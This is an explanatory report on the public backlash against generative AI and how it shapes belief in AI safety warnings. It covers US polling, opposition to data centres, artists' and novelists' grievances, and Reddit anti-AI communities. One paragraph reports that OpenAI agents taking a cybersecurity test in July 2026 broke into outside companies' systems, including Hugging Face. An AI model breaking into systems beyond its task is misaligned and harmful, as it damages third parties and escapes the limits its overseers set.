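# Public backlash against generative AI and how it affects the reception of AI safety claims

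## What are the backlash and the safety claims?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code after training on large collections of existing work. The best-known example is ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Public hostility to such systems and their makers has since grown into a backlash, seen in opinion polls, boycotts, protests, lawsuits, strikes and votes. Over the same years, researchers and campaigners have made two AI safety claims. They say that more advanced AI could cause catastrophes, including human extinction, if people misuse it or lose control of it, and that this risk calls for action now.

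Hostility to generative AI could make people more or less likely to believe warnings about its dangers. People who dislike a technology tend to believe bad things about it. But someone who despises generative AI because it seems shoddy may doubt that it could end civilisation, and someone who deeply distrusts the companies may take their warnings for advertising. Finding out which reaction prevails requires some knowledge of what the systems are, who objects to them and on what grounds.

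### How developers train a language model

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model, much of it from the internet. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a passage. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make that token more likely. After trillions of such corrections, the model can write grammatically, recall facts and produce working code, though nobody programmed those abilities individually. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes pretraining as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. In a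 later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model answers questions or attempts tasks, and each attempt receives a score from human raters, from a second model that imitates such raters, or from an automatic check such as whether a program runs. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This helps turn a text predictor into an assistant, and increasingly into an agent, which pursues a goal through many steps on a computer with little supervision.

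Image generators learn from captioned pictures instead, but they too depend on other people's work. The artists' grievance stems from that dependence. Next-token prediction is also the source of the common jibe that chatbots only guess the next word. The safety worry is more about reinforcement learning, because a score can reward behaviour the developer never wanted.

### Who complains of what

Complaints about AI fall roughly into three kinds, and different people have pressed each.

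AI ethics is a research and advocacy tradition concerned with present harms, including bias, surveillance, labour exploitation and the use of people's data without consent. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks*, an October 2023 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, calls people in this tradition "reformers" and names Safiya Umoja Noble, Cathy O'Neil and Joy Buolamwini among them. Their examples include policing systems that disproportionately lead to the arrest of people of colour, software that marks down résumés it classifies as feminine, and low-paid contractors in Kenya who did traumatic work for OpenAI. Artists and authors have also complained that companies trained AI on their copyrighted work without paying them. Many internet users object to "slop", a pejorative term for low-quality, mass-produced AI content.

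The second kind of complaint concerns jobs and power. Artists make it too, because systems that learned from their pictures now compete for their commissions. American screenwriters' and actors' unions made limits on AI a demand of their strikes in 2023. Some opponents go further and see AI as a project that wealthy elites are imposing on an unwilling public, a view known as AI populism. Its most tangible target is the data centre, a warehouse of computers where companies train and run their models. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin for *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that these buildings represent voters' fear of losing their livelihoods, rising energy prices and the "corruption" of "Big Tech oligarchs".

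The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders, forums and campaign groups that have organised around preventing catastrophe from AI. The gravest concern is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The community's most eminent advocates are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made current systems possible. Much of its early money came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and calculation. Critics of effective altruism have often criticised AI safety as well. Opponents call people who think AI may well destroy humanity "doomers", while Schneier and Sanders prefer "doomsayers".

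These complaints can overlap. Schneier and Sanders themselves quote the science-fiction author Ted Chiang's view that fear of a runaway AI is really fear of uncontrolled capitalism, which would make the third complaint part of the second. Most safety researchers would reject that view because they think a public or non-profit laboratory could lose control of a system just as a company could.

### From 2022 to 2026

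Image generators such as DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion reached a wide public during 2022, and ChatGPT followed in November. The first large public warning came within four months, when the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute was already among the most vocal advocates of AI regulation; Fortune (2023) named the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as co-founders. The letter eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures. It drew on all three kinds of complaint, with questions about propaganda, the automation of jobs and nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and it said that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide such things.

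A second, narrower statement followed on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of three leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) added that the harms people already felt also needed attention, but the statement did not mention them.

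Opposition to AI spread in 2025 and 2026, and much of it had little to do with extinction. In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first American state to enforce a moratorium on data centres, according to a WIRED post reproduced in Drudge Retort's *How Public Opinion Is Turning Against AI* (2026). Kanchwala reports in *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* that voters in that November's midterms backed restrictions in almost every local ballot contest that analysts tracked. Fox Business' *Voters reject data center expansion across US* attributes these votes to electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction. The elections as a whole are weaker evidence of voters' views on AI, because voters were more concerned about the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy, as Nazzaro and Frazin point out.

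Meanwhile, people warning about AI gained incidents to cite. In July 2026, while taking a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from the same month, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development.

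In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused the industry's leaders of "gambling with our lives". Days later, on 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay arguing that the industry "must slow the pace" at which it improves its models. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Amodei feared AI might soon improve itself faster than companies could control it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Amodei also addressed why a pause made sense now if it had not in 2023. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes his argument that the models of that time could not act coherently as agents and were incapable of serious deception or cyberattacks.

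Rival AI companies agreed on safety but faced obstacles to acting on it. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed among these competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and resistance from President Trump. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, and their leaders called for action again on 30 November. Amodei asked Congress to let the government halt dangerous models and said Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next one by at least six weeks, while Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people. An Axios column, reposted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), observed that there was still no new law eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* nonetheless judged legislation more likely than before, because of the Democrats'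 victories and growing public concern about security and the economy. If that is right, the backlash can help safety campaigners in Congress even if it doesn't persuade voters that AI might kill everyone.

### Five ways hostility could change belief

It is harder to say how the backlash affects whether people are persuaded by AI safety warnings. Hostility to AI could affect a person's judgment of the warnings in at least five ways.

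Disliking AI in general may make people see it as more dangerous. Someone who blames AI for a bad job market and a spoiled internet may judge the next accusation more by their low opinion of AI than by the argument for it. Bright (2026), in *The anti-AI uprising is here*, moves from uncompensated artists to energy and water use, then to vanished industries, and ends by saying that AI "may simply kill us all". The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Industry Thinks It Has a PR Problem* likewise combines job insecurity, the decay of the internet and catastrophe into one grim future, and presents not building AI as the ordinary person's response. If people do reason this way, even grievances with no logical bearing on extinction, such as unpaid use of drawings, should correlate with greater belief that AI could cause it.

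Contempt for AI, by contrast, can lead people to dismiss warnings about superintelligence. Capability scepticism, the view that current AI systems are much less able than their makers say, has scholarly supporters, notably the critics who described language models as "stochastic parrots". A reader who commented under Schneier and Sanders' essay in 2023 expected people to regard language models as a joke within a year or two. He thought the true dangers were surveillance and the exploitation of vulnerable minds. Because he considered the technology both harmful and feeble, he could be hostile to it and still find talk of superintelligence absurd.

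Some people also distrust those who issue the warnings. On the day the extinction statement appeared, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether it was a marketing ploy. Schneier and Sanders suspected that the rules Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg were asking for would burden start-ups and protect the leading companies. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made a similar charge of "regulatory capture" against Amodei's plan in 2026, and Anthropic's record stock-market flotation less than two weeks before the November essay did not ease such suspicions. Yet distrust of the companies need not discredit a warning. Someone who thinks they are reckless has an extra reason to fear what they build, and some of the people issuing warnings, including Coxon, gave up their place in the industry to do so.

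A fourth route is the distraction claim, which holds that talk of existential risk draws attention or resources away from present harms. Schneier and Sanders endorse a version of it, though they also think a civilisation can tackle more than one problem at a time. Another commenter on their essay objected that many forecasters now expected human-level AI within ten years, which would make the danger a present concern too. The claim is about priority, so a person could accept it and still fully agree with the extinction statement. But someone who resents the attention given to existential risk may become less willing to accept the argument for it. Researchers cannot tell this reluctance from a difference in priorities if their survey covers only which risk matters most.

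Finally, political allegiance may decide whom people listen to. Trump backed data centres and resisted a slowdown, while Democrats used the data centres to attack their opponents in campaigns. A loyal voter on either side could adopt the party's whole view of AI, including its view of extinction risk, without evaluating it. Party positions were shifting in 2026, however. Nazzaro and Frazin report that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promised to make his state the "epicenter of AI development" but later announced a halt to data centre permits, and still lost his seat.

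### What evidence would tell them apart

All five can operate at once, in the same country and even in the same person. An illustrator may find AI sinister because it took her commissions, laughable because it draws hands badly, and suspect because billionaires sell it. Opposite effects can also cancel out. Suppose that of 100 hostile people, 50 think AI is powerful and 35 of those believe the warnings, while 50 think it is useless and only 15 of those do. Half of the hostile group then believes the warnings. If half of everyone else does too, a pollster will find no link between hostility and belief, even though hostility made some people more likely to believe the warnings and others less likely.

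Researchers therefore first need to put all the questions to the same people. Tech Trenches' *Everyone Hates AI. Half of Them Use It* illustrates the problem with using separate polls. One 2026 poll found 52% of Americans more concerned than excited about AI, and another found 52% of workers using it on the job, but the two figures don't show how many people belong to both groups. A single survey that measures dislike of AI, trust, political party and opinion of AI's abilities can show which of these is associated with belief in catastrophe when the others are equal, but it can't establish cause, since fear of extinction may lead people to dislike chatbots.

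Interviewing the same people more than once, such as in spring and again in autumn, helps researchers establish the order of events. They can check whether people who were hostile in spring had become more convinced by autumn than others who started with the same belief. Polls that draw a new sample each time show only that two averages rose together, and an event like the July break-in could have raised both.

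A survey experiment randomly assigns respondents to read different texts and compares their answers, so prior opinion doesn't determine who reads what. Researchers can isolate distrust by attributing the same warning to a chief executive for some readers and to an independent scientist for others. They can test whether dislike of generative AI spreads to views on extinction risk by having only some respondents read about unpaid artists before everyone answers a question about extinction. The weakness is that respondents answer minutes after reading a short text, while real hostility may come from experiences that researchers can't randomly assign, such as an illustrator's three years of lost work.

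## How widespread is hostility to AI, and what is it about?

In the United States, where most of the polling comes from, about half of adults are more worried than pleased about AI. That share has barely changed since 2023, but opposition to data centres grew very quickly in 2025 and 2026. The two attitudes have different causes and are held by partly different people, so anyone studying how the backlash affects belief in AI risk has to choose which one to measure.

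### The general mood

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has used the same question since 2021 to ask whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The latest answers came from 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. The table gives the percentages from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), along with the "more concerned" share in two age groups.

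| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 | 41 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 | 43 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 | 59 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 | 56 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 52 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 | 47 |

Almost the whole rise came in 2023. Chatbots spread that year, but the pause letter and the extinction statement also came out then, so we can't tell from the totals whether people were reacting to the products or to the warnings. Since then the total has stayed flat partly because age groups moved in opposite directions. Concern among adults under 30 rose from 39% to 55% in two years, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47% in three years. Each age group is only part of the sample, so a single year's figure could be off by several points,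 but both trends continued over successive surveys.

Other survey questions give less consistent results. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac University in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025. Pew's figure rose by only two points over roughly the same period. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked about AI's effect on the country over the next ten years. In spring 2026, 42% expected it to be negative and 17% positive, according to the center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*. By summer the negative share was 39%, a statistically insignificant change. General opinion may have worsened somewhat after 2025, but the only evidence of a large shift is the Quinnipiac question.

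Majorities also think AI is moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% held this view in a survey of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a University of Chicago research institute. Only 8% thought development was too slow. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 63% of 5,119 adults said "too quickly" in February, and YouGov (2026) found 65% at the start of June. Wanting slower development is not quite hostility, since a person can enjoy using a chatbot and still want its makers to slow down. Small changes in these figures also mean little, since another Economist/YouGov poll found 71% only a few weeks before YouGov's 65% (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

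### The turn against data centres

Marquette University's law school asks registered voters in Wisconsin whether the costs of data centres outweigh the benefits. In its poll of 846 voters on 15–22 October 2025, 55% said they did, according to Washington Examiner's *Wisconsin voters believe data center costs not worth the benefit* (2025). By February 2026 the figure was 70%. The poll's director, Charles Franklin, called this one of the most sudden changes of opinion in the poll's 14 years, according to Marquette Today's *Insight from the Marquette Law School Poll goes beyond election contests* (2026). The figure reached 76% in July, according to The Daily Reporter (2026). It rose less in Marquette's national poll, from 62% in January to 69% in April, according to Columbia Gorge News.

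Gallup asked Americans on 2–18 March 2026 whether they would favour or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI. Jones (2026) reports in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* that 71% were opposed, 48% of them strongly. In the same survey, 53% said they would oppose a local nuclear power plant.

Annenberg's survey in February and March found 49% opposed to new data centres in their area, 22 points below Gallup's figure for nearly the same weeks. The most likely reason is that Annenberg let respondents say they neither supported nor opposed them, while none of Gallup's four answers was neutral. Perhaps a fifth of the public had no firm view in March but opposed data centres when given no neutral option. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition on the same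 question had risen to 61% by the summer, in a sample of 1,320 citizens. Support had fallen from 21% to 14%, and the neutral share had fallen by about five points.

During those four months, Annenberg found no significant change in people's expectations of AI or in their wish for more regulation, so growing dislike of AI can't explain why so many more people came to oppose data centres. The heaviest AI users were almost as likely to oppose living near a data centre (60%) as people who had not used AI in the past month (64%).

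Many voters evidently oppose AI data centres anywhere in the United States, not just near their homes. In early September 2026, the New York Times and Siena University asked 1,503 likely voters about building them in the country generally, without mentioning the voters' own area. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) reports that 61% were opposed and 34% in favour. The "not in my backyard" attitude that Gallup gave as the reason for the opposition therefore explains only part of it.

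### What people object to

In a separate Gallup survey in April, half of those who opposed local data centres mentioned the resources the centres consume, with 18% naming water and 18% energy. About a fifth mentioned traffic, land use or other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills. The New York Times/Siena poll gave similar results, with 32% citing water or the environment as their biggest worry, 18% a general distrust or dislike of AI, and 9% the effect on local economies and jobs. These answers lend little support to Steinhauser's view that data centres represent voters' fears about their livelihoods and "Big Tech oligarchs". Most respondents talked about the data centre itself, though people don't always give pollsters their deepest reasons.

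Concern about AI's environmental impact has grown quickly. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll of 3,424 adults that AP-NORC conducted with a university's energy policy institute on 7–24 July. In that poll, 53% were extremely or very concerned about the impact, up from 41% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 38% to 60%. Only about three in ten Americans are as concerned about meat production or air travel, according to Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*.

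People also have other grievances about AI itself. Across its spring and summer surveys, Annenberg asked about 13 areas of life and, for each, subtracted the share expecting harm from the share expecting benefit. Privacy and data security scored worst, at minus 63 points, followed by children's safety online at minus 50, jobs at minus 46, and the accuracy of news and information at minus 39. Education scored only minus 11, although Quinnipiac found that a growing majority expects AI to do harm there. Annenberg's category was broader, as it also included learning skills. Medical research was the only area with a positive score, at plus 41.

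Fear of job losses is widespread and rising. In Pew's June survey, 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that seven in ten expected job losses and that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic. In a May CBS News (2026) poll of 2,064 adults, however, younger adults were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect fewer jobs, though most younger adults still did.

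Resentment of the owners' wealth and power is harder to find in these polls because few questions address it directly. It is central to what the writer Jasmine Sun calls AI populism, the belief that a few rich people will take the gains and that everyone else had no say. People can believe both without having a low opinion of the technology, and can even use a chatbot every day. Nancy Antunes, a retired Democrat in Massachusetts, expressed the second belief when she told the Associated Press that "decisions are being made for the company, not for the community".

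Some poll results fit this picture. Gottfried and colleagues found that 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it. In AP-NORC's September poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either one. But people can doubt the competence of companies or Congress without believing that an elite is imposing AI on them. To count AI populists, a pollster would have to ask people who they think benefits from AI and who decided on it.

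### Party, age and country

Republicans used to be more hostile to AI than Democrats. Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that Republicans were more often concerned in Pew's surveys from 2021 until June 2025, when the two parties were about even, at 50% and 51%. Since then, Democrats have become the more hostile party on several measures. In AP-NORC's September poll, 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. In Wisconsin, the share of Democrats who thought the costs of data centres outweighed the benefits rose from 56% to 85% between October and February, while Republican opinion hardly changed.

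Party loyalty probably explains some of this. Between 2024 and 2026, as a Republican president replaced a Democratic one, the share of Democrats without confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the Republican share fell from 70% to 61%. But Democrats also worry more about the environment, which could have turned them against data centres without any cue from their leaders. The parties remain closer on AI than on many other issues. In YouGov's poll at the start of June, 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, only five points fewer than Democrats, and Annenberg found that majorities of both parties opposed local data centres.

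Younger and older adults differ more in what they expect of AI than in how fast they think it is moving. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48% of adults under 30 in Pew's February survey expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of those aged 65 or over. Much of that gap comes from older people's uncertainty, since 21% of them said they were not sure and 8% of the younger group did. The same survey found almost no difference by age in views on speed. An AP-NORC poll found young people more worried than people over 60, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), but Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported the opposite from a poll of registered voters.

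The United States may also be unusually concerned about AI. Pew Research Center found less concern in many of the 24 other countries where it has asked. American results are therefore a poor guide to how Europeans or Asians would respond to warnings of catastrophe.

### Why use and dislike rise together

Americans have taken up AI quickly over the same years. About half of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to Gottfried and colleagues. The change in question wording is unlikely to explain the increase, because the 2024 question asked whether people had ever used one, which if anything should have made that year's figure higher. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share who never use AI in everyday life fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025.

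In Annenberg's summer survey, people who used AI more were less likely to expect it to have a negative effect on the country. Of those who had not used it in the past month, 54% expected a negative effect, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. They can't tell from this whether using AI makes people less negative about it or whether people who are less negative choose to use it.

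Yet young people, who use chatbots the most, are also the most negative about AI. In Pew's survey, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots and 48% expected AI to harm society, compared with 23% and 35% of people aged 65 and over. Users can still be less negative than non-users within each age group. To take invented figures, suppose that 40% of young users and 64% of young non-users are negative, which gives 48% of all young people. Suppose also that 25% of older users and 38% of older non-users are negative, which gives 35% of all older people. Something else about being young, such as looking for a first job, would then account for the difference between the age groups.

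People can also benefit from a chatbot while expecting it to harm others. Pew's respondents were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity, while only 5% said they hurt it. A student who finishes an essay sooner with a chatbot may still think that widespread use of chatbots for essays is bad for education. People also don't necessarily approve of the AI they use. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries that search engines put at the top of their results, and many of them presumably never asked for one.

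In a February poll by YouGov (2026), 63% of Americans had used AI and 58% had little or no trust in it, so many of those who distrust AI must have used it. These totals don't show how impressed they were. Their experience could affect whether they dismiss warnings about powerful AI, since people who had avoided the technology might well think it useless.

### How much it matters to people, and what they did

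In the New York Times/Siena poll, 61% opposed AI data centres, but the subject was not a priority for most voters, who put the economy and foreign policy ahead of it. Pollsters call the importance people attach to an issue its salience, and it often determines whether an opinion affects votes. In the midterms, voters likewise backed local restrictions on data centres but were more concerned about the economy.

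An issue that few people nationally consider a priority can still provoke fierce local campaigns. Nearly half of Americans told Gallup they were strongly opposed to a data centre in their area, and a few hundred people who feel that way can fill a planning meeting. By the summer of 2026, Annenberg's researchers had noted protests against construction in dozens of states, in addition to the halts in New York and Texas. The Daily Reporter found politicians of both parties in Wisconsin repeating the arguments against data centres. The companies had little public support. A survey of more than 3,200 adults for the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* found that 65% opposed a data centre in their area.

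Most of the public wanted conditions on data centres rather than a ban on building them. AP-NORC's July poll found majority support, regardless of party, for making data centres use clean energy, making them pay for electricity grid upgrades, and limiting the number companies can build. In the New York Times/Siena poll, only 38% supported a total ban. These conditions would raise the cost of AI development and might slow it, but people can support them without thinking AI is dangerous.

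### What the questions leave out

Most of these polls use the term "AI", which means different things to different people. In February, Pew asked respondents which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about three in ten named chatbots, 7% images and videos, and 6% generative AI or language models. Together, a little over two-fifths thought first of something that clearly counts as generative AI. Another 8% thought of robots and science fiction, including *The Terminator*. None of the questions here is about whether companies should train on artists' work without permission, or how people feel about a feed full of synthetic pictures.

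Fear of catastrophe can produce the answers that pollsters count as hostility. Someone who is happy with chatbots but thinks a later system might escape control will say that AI is moving too fast, and will probably be more concerned than excited. In AP-NORC's September poll, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, about as many as wanted it to protect workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving lorries, but he also brought up *The Terminator*.

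If people who were hostile to AI by Pew's question were also more likely to fear extinction, that might mean only that the hostility and extinction questions measured the same fear. Data-centre polls avoid most of this overlap, but they measure feelings about water and electricity more than about AI. A question about the unpaid use of drawings would avoid both problems.

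## Why are artists and online communities hostile, and what do they make of AI risk?

Artists have complained about the unpaid use of their drawings since image generators became popular in 2022, though pollsters rarely ask about it. Most of their other grievances are also about work, including lost commissions, imitations of their style, and less respect for skills that took years to learn. Online communities that share these grievances have made rules against AI and enforce them with bans, blocks and public accusations. Researchers who study these groups have mostly asked about jobs, pay and manners, not extinction. The artists and writers who have spoken publicly about catastrophe disagree with one another, and it's hard to guess their views from how much they dislike generative AI.

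### Consent and payment

Developers trained image generators on people's pictures, almost always without asking permission. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025), based on interviews with 20 creative professionals, sums up their expectations as consent, credit and compensation. Money doesn't seem to be the main issue for many artists. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) reports answers from about 250 artists, 81% of whom wanted developers to disclose in detail which art they train on. They agreed much less about payment. The largest group, 22%, would ask for nothing as long as nobody used the model for profit, and another 20% would have donated their work freely.

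Novelists have the same complaint. The University of Cambridge surveyed 258 authors and 74 people in the book trade, according to The Bookseller. The university's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that 59% of the novelists say they know companies have trained language models on their writing without permission or payment. Gina Neff, who runs the research centre behind the survey, accused the British government of putting technology companies' access to data ahead of the country's creative industries. A government spokesperson replied that the government wanted both innovation and strong protections for creators, according to Sky News' *Half of novelists fear AI will replace them entirely* (2025).

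Creators have also gone to court, with mixed results. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three American authors sued the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training a language model on books was fair use, meaning copyright law allows it without the author's permission. He also ruled that this did not excuse Anthropic for building a library of millions of pirated copies. That September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, because of the piracy. The authors lost on training itself, which is the practice creators most object to. Under this ruling, a company can buy a book, scan it and train on it, though other American judges don't have to follow Alsup's decision.

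Artists' complaint that their work was used without consent has no bearing on whether the safety claims are true, but someone whose novel a company pirated has reason to doubt what else that company says.

### Lost commissions

Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 illustrators, designers, animators and other visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026. Four in five believed they were competing with generative AI. Nine in ten said it had reduced their opportunities to earn, and 54% said it had already reduced their income. One art director had lost a job over it. More often, the work had changed or got worse. Clients sent artists AI-generated pictures to build on, and a third of respondents had less time to finish a task. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* cites research finding that freelancers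 and early-career artists suffer most when clients use the speed of AI as a reason to pay less.

In the Cambridge survey, 39% of novelists said generative AI had already cut their income, for example because they had lost the other work that helps them afford to write fiction. Most (85%) expected it to lower their income in future, and 51% thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely.

A novelist who expects that probably doesn't think AI is weak, but many visual artists do think its work is poor. An illustrator told Jiang and colleagues of trying AI tools for still pictures and short animations and never getting a usable result. A comic artist thought the pictures looked terrible and was demoralised that part of the public didn't seem to care. On that view, AI takes work because clients will accept something worse for less money. Polls that ask artists whether AI threatens their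 jobs therefore don't measure whether they think it is capable.

### Imitation of style and likeness

Anyone with a few dozen of an illustrator's pictures can train an existing image generator a little further to produce new pictures in the same style. Copyright generally protects particular works and not a style, so the illustrator has little recourse. *Glaze* (2023) describes a tool that makes small changes to a picture so that a model trained on it learns the wrong style. Its developers also surveyed artists recruited through professional artists' groups. Of those surveyed, 78% expected such imitation to affect their job security, and 94% expected it to affect that of newer artists. About a quarter said AI art had already affected job security. The developers were surprised that many artists objected more to companies scraping their work without permission or pay than to the existence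 of AI art.

The risk that actors could lose control of their faces or voices was one of the issues in the Hollywood strikes of 2023. The screenwriters' union stopped work for 148 days from 2 May, and the actors' union for 118 days from 14 July. Under the writers' new contract, studios could not require a writer to use AI, could not treat its output as a writer's work, and had to tell writers when material they were given was AI-generated. The actors' contract required studios to get a performer's consent, and to pay, before using a digital replica of them. Neither contract banned AI, and a screenwriter could still use it if the studio agreed.

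Most illustrators can't bargain this way. Only 12% of Jiang and colleagues' respondents belonged to a union or similar organisation, and 57% felt AI had weakened their negotiating position. They resist individually, by refusing to use AI and choosing clients who don't want it, and some have dropped software such as Adobe's.

### Craft, and opinion in the games industry

The complaint about craft is harder to quantify. People who buy a handmade picture are paying partly for the effort and skill, and artists fear that a flood of instant pictures will make buyers stop valuing either. An illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that younger artists were giving up because they saw no future in art. Some artists had the opposite experience, including an illustrator and printmaker who said that AI had brought in more customers because people cared about handmade things more than one might think.

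As far as surveys show, hostility has grown fastest among people who make video games. In the Game Developers Conference (GDC) 2026 survey of more than 2,300 people in the industry, 52% said generative AI was having a negative effect on the industry, up from 30% in 2025 and 18% in 2024. Only 7% said the effect was positive. Artists were the most negative, at 64%, but 59% of programmers also said the effect was negative, so the hostility isn't confined to people whose art was used as training data.

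The organisers changed some questions in 2026 and tried to reach more kinds of people, including marketers, executives and investors, so the years aren't strictly comparable. The changes probably don't explain the rise, because executives and business staff were more favourable towards AI than most developers. Layoffs may explain some of it. More than a quarter of respondents had lost a job in the previous two years, and people in a shrinking industry have more reason to resent a tool that does some of their work. Some of the 36% who used AI at work felt they had to. A developer in Ukraine called AI theft but expected to be fired for not using it, according to Wccftech, while another would rather "quit the industry than use generative AI", as TechSpot reported.

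Game makers have excluded AI from their prizes too. In December 2025 the Indie Game Awards withdrew two awards, including Game of the Year, from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*. Its French developer, Sandfall Interactive, had declared that it used no generative AI, then confirmed on the day of the ceremony that it had used some AI art during production. Sandfall had already removed the art from the game, but the organisers disqualified it for how it was made. Conventions apply similar rules to the stalls where artists sell their work, and one of Jiang and colleagues' respondents said that most conventions now ban AI there.

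How hostile artists appear depends greatly on who answers the survey. In Jiang and colleagues' survey, 99% of respondents disliked generative AI and 92% strongly disliked it. But most came from the social network of the first author, an illustrator, and the invitation said the study was about effects on the workplace, which would attract people with complaints. Among the artists in *When Algorithms Meet Artists*, 61% saw AI models as a threat to art workers, yet 46% called them a positive development in art. The shares add up to more than 100%, so some artists held both views.

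### "Slop", "clankers" and bans on Reddit

Hostile internet users have their own vocabulary. "Slop" became so common that Merriam-Webster made it the word of the year for 2025. "Clanker", an insult for robots in *Star Wars*, is now used for chatbots and other AI systems. People who promote AI are called "AI bros", and people attached to their chatbots are called "cogsuckers". The two best-known words, "slop" and "clanker", suggest different attitudes. People who call AI pictures slop are saying that the pictures are worthless. "Clanker" imitates a slur against people, usually as a joke, but those who use it are treating the machine as an intruder and not just a bad product.

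In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how people talk about AI on Reddit. They collected 931,640 posts, written between November 2022 and June 2026, from 25 subreddits, which are Reddit's user-run forums. Fifteen opposed AI, four supported it, two hosted debate between the sides, and four were large general forums about AI. After removing deleted and very short posts, the researchers used a language model to label whether each remaining post was toxic and whom it attacked. They counted a post as toxic if it was so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably make people leave the discussion.

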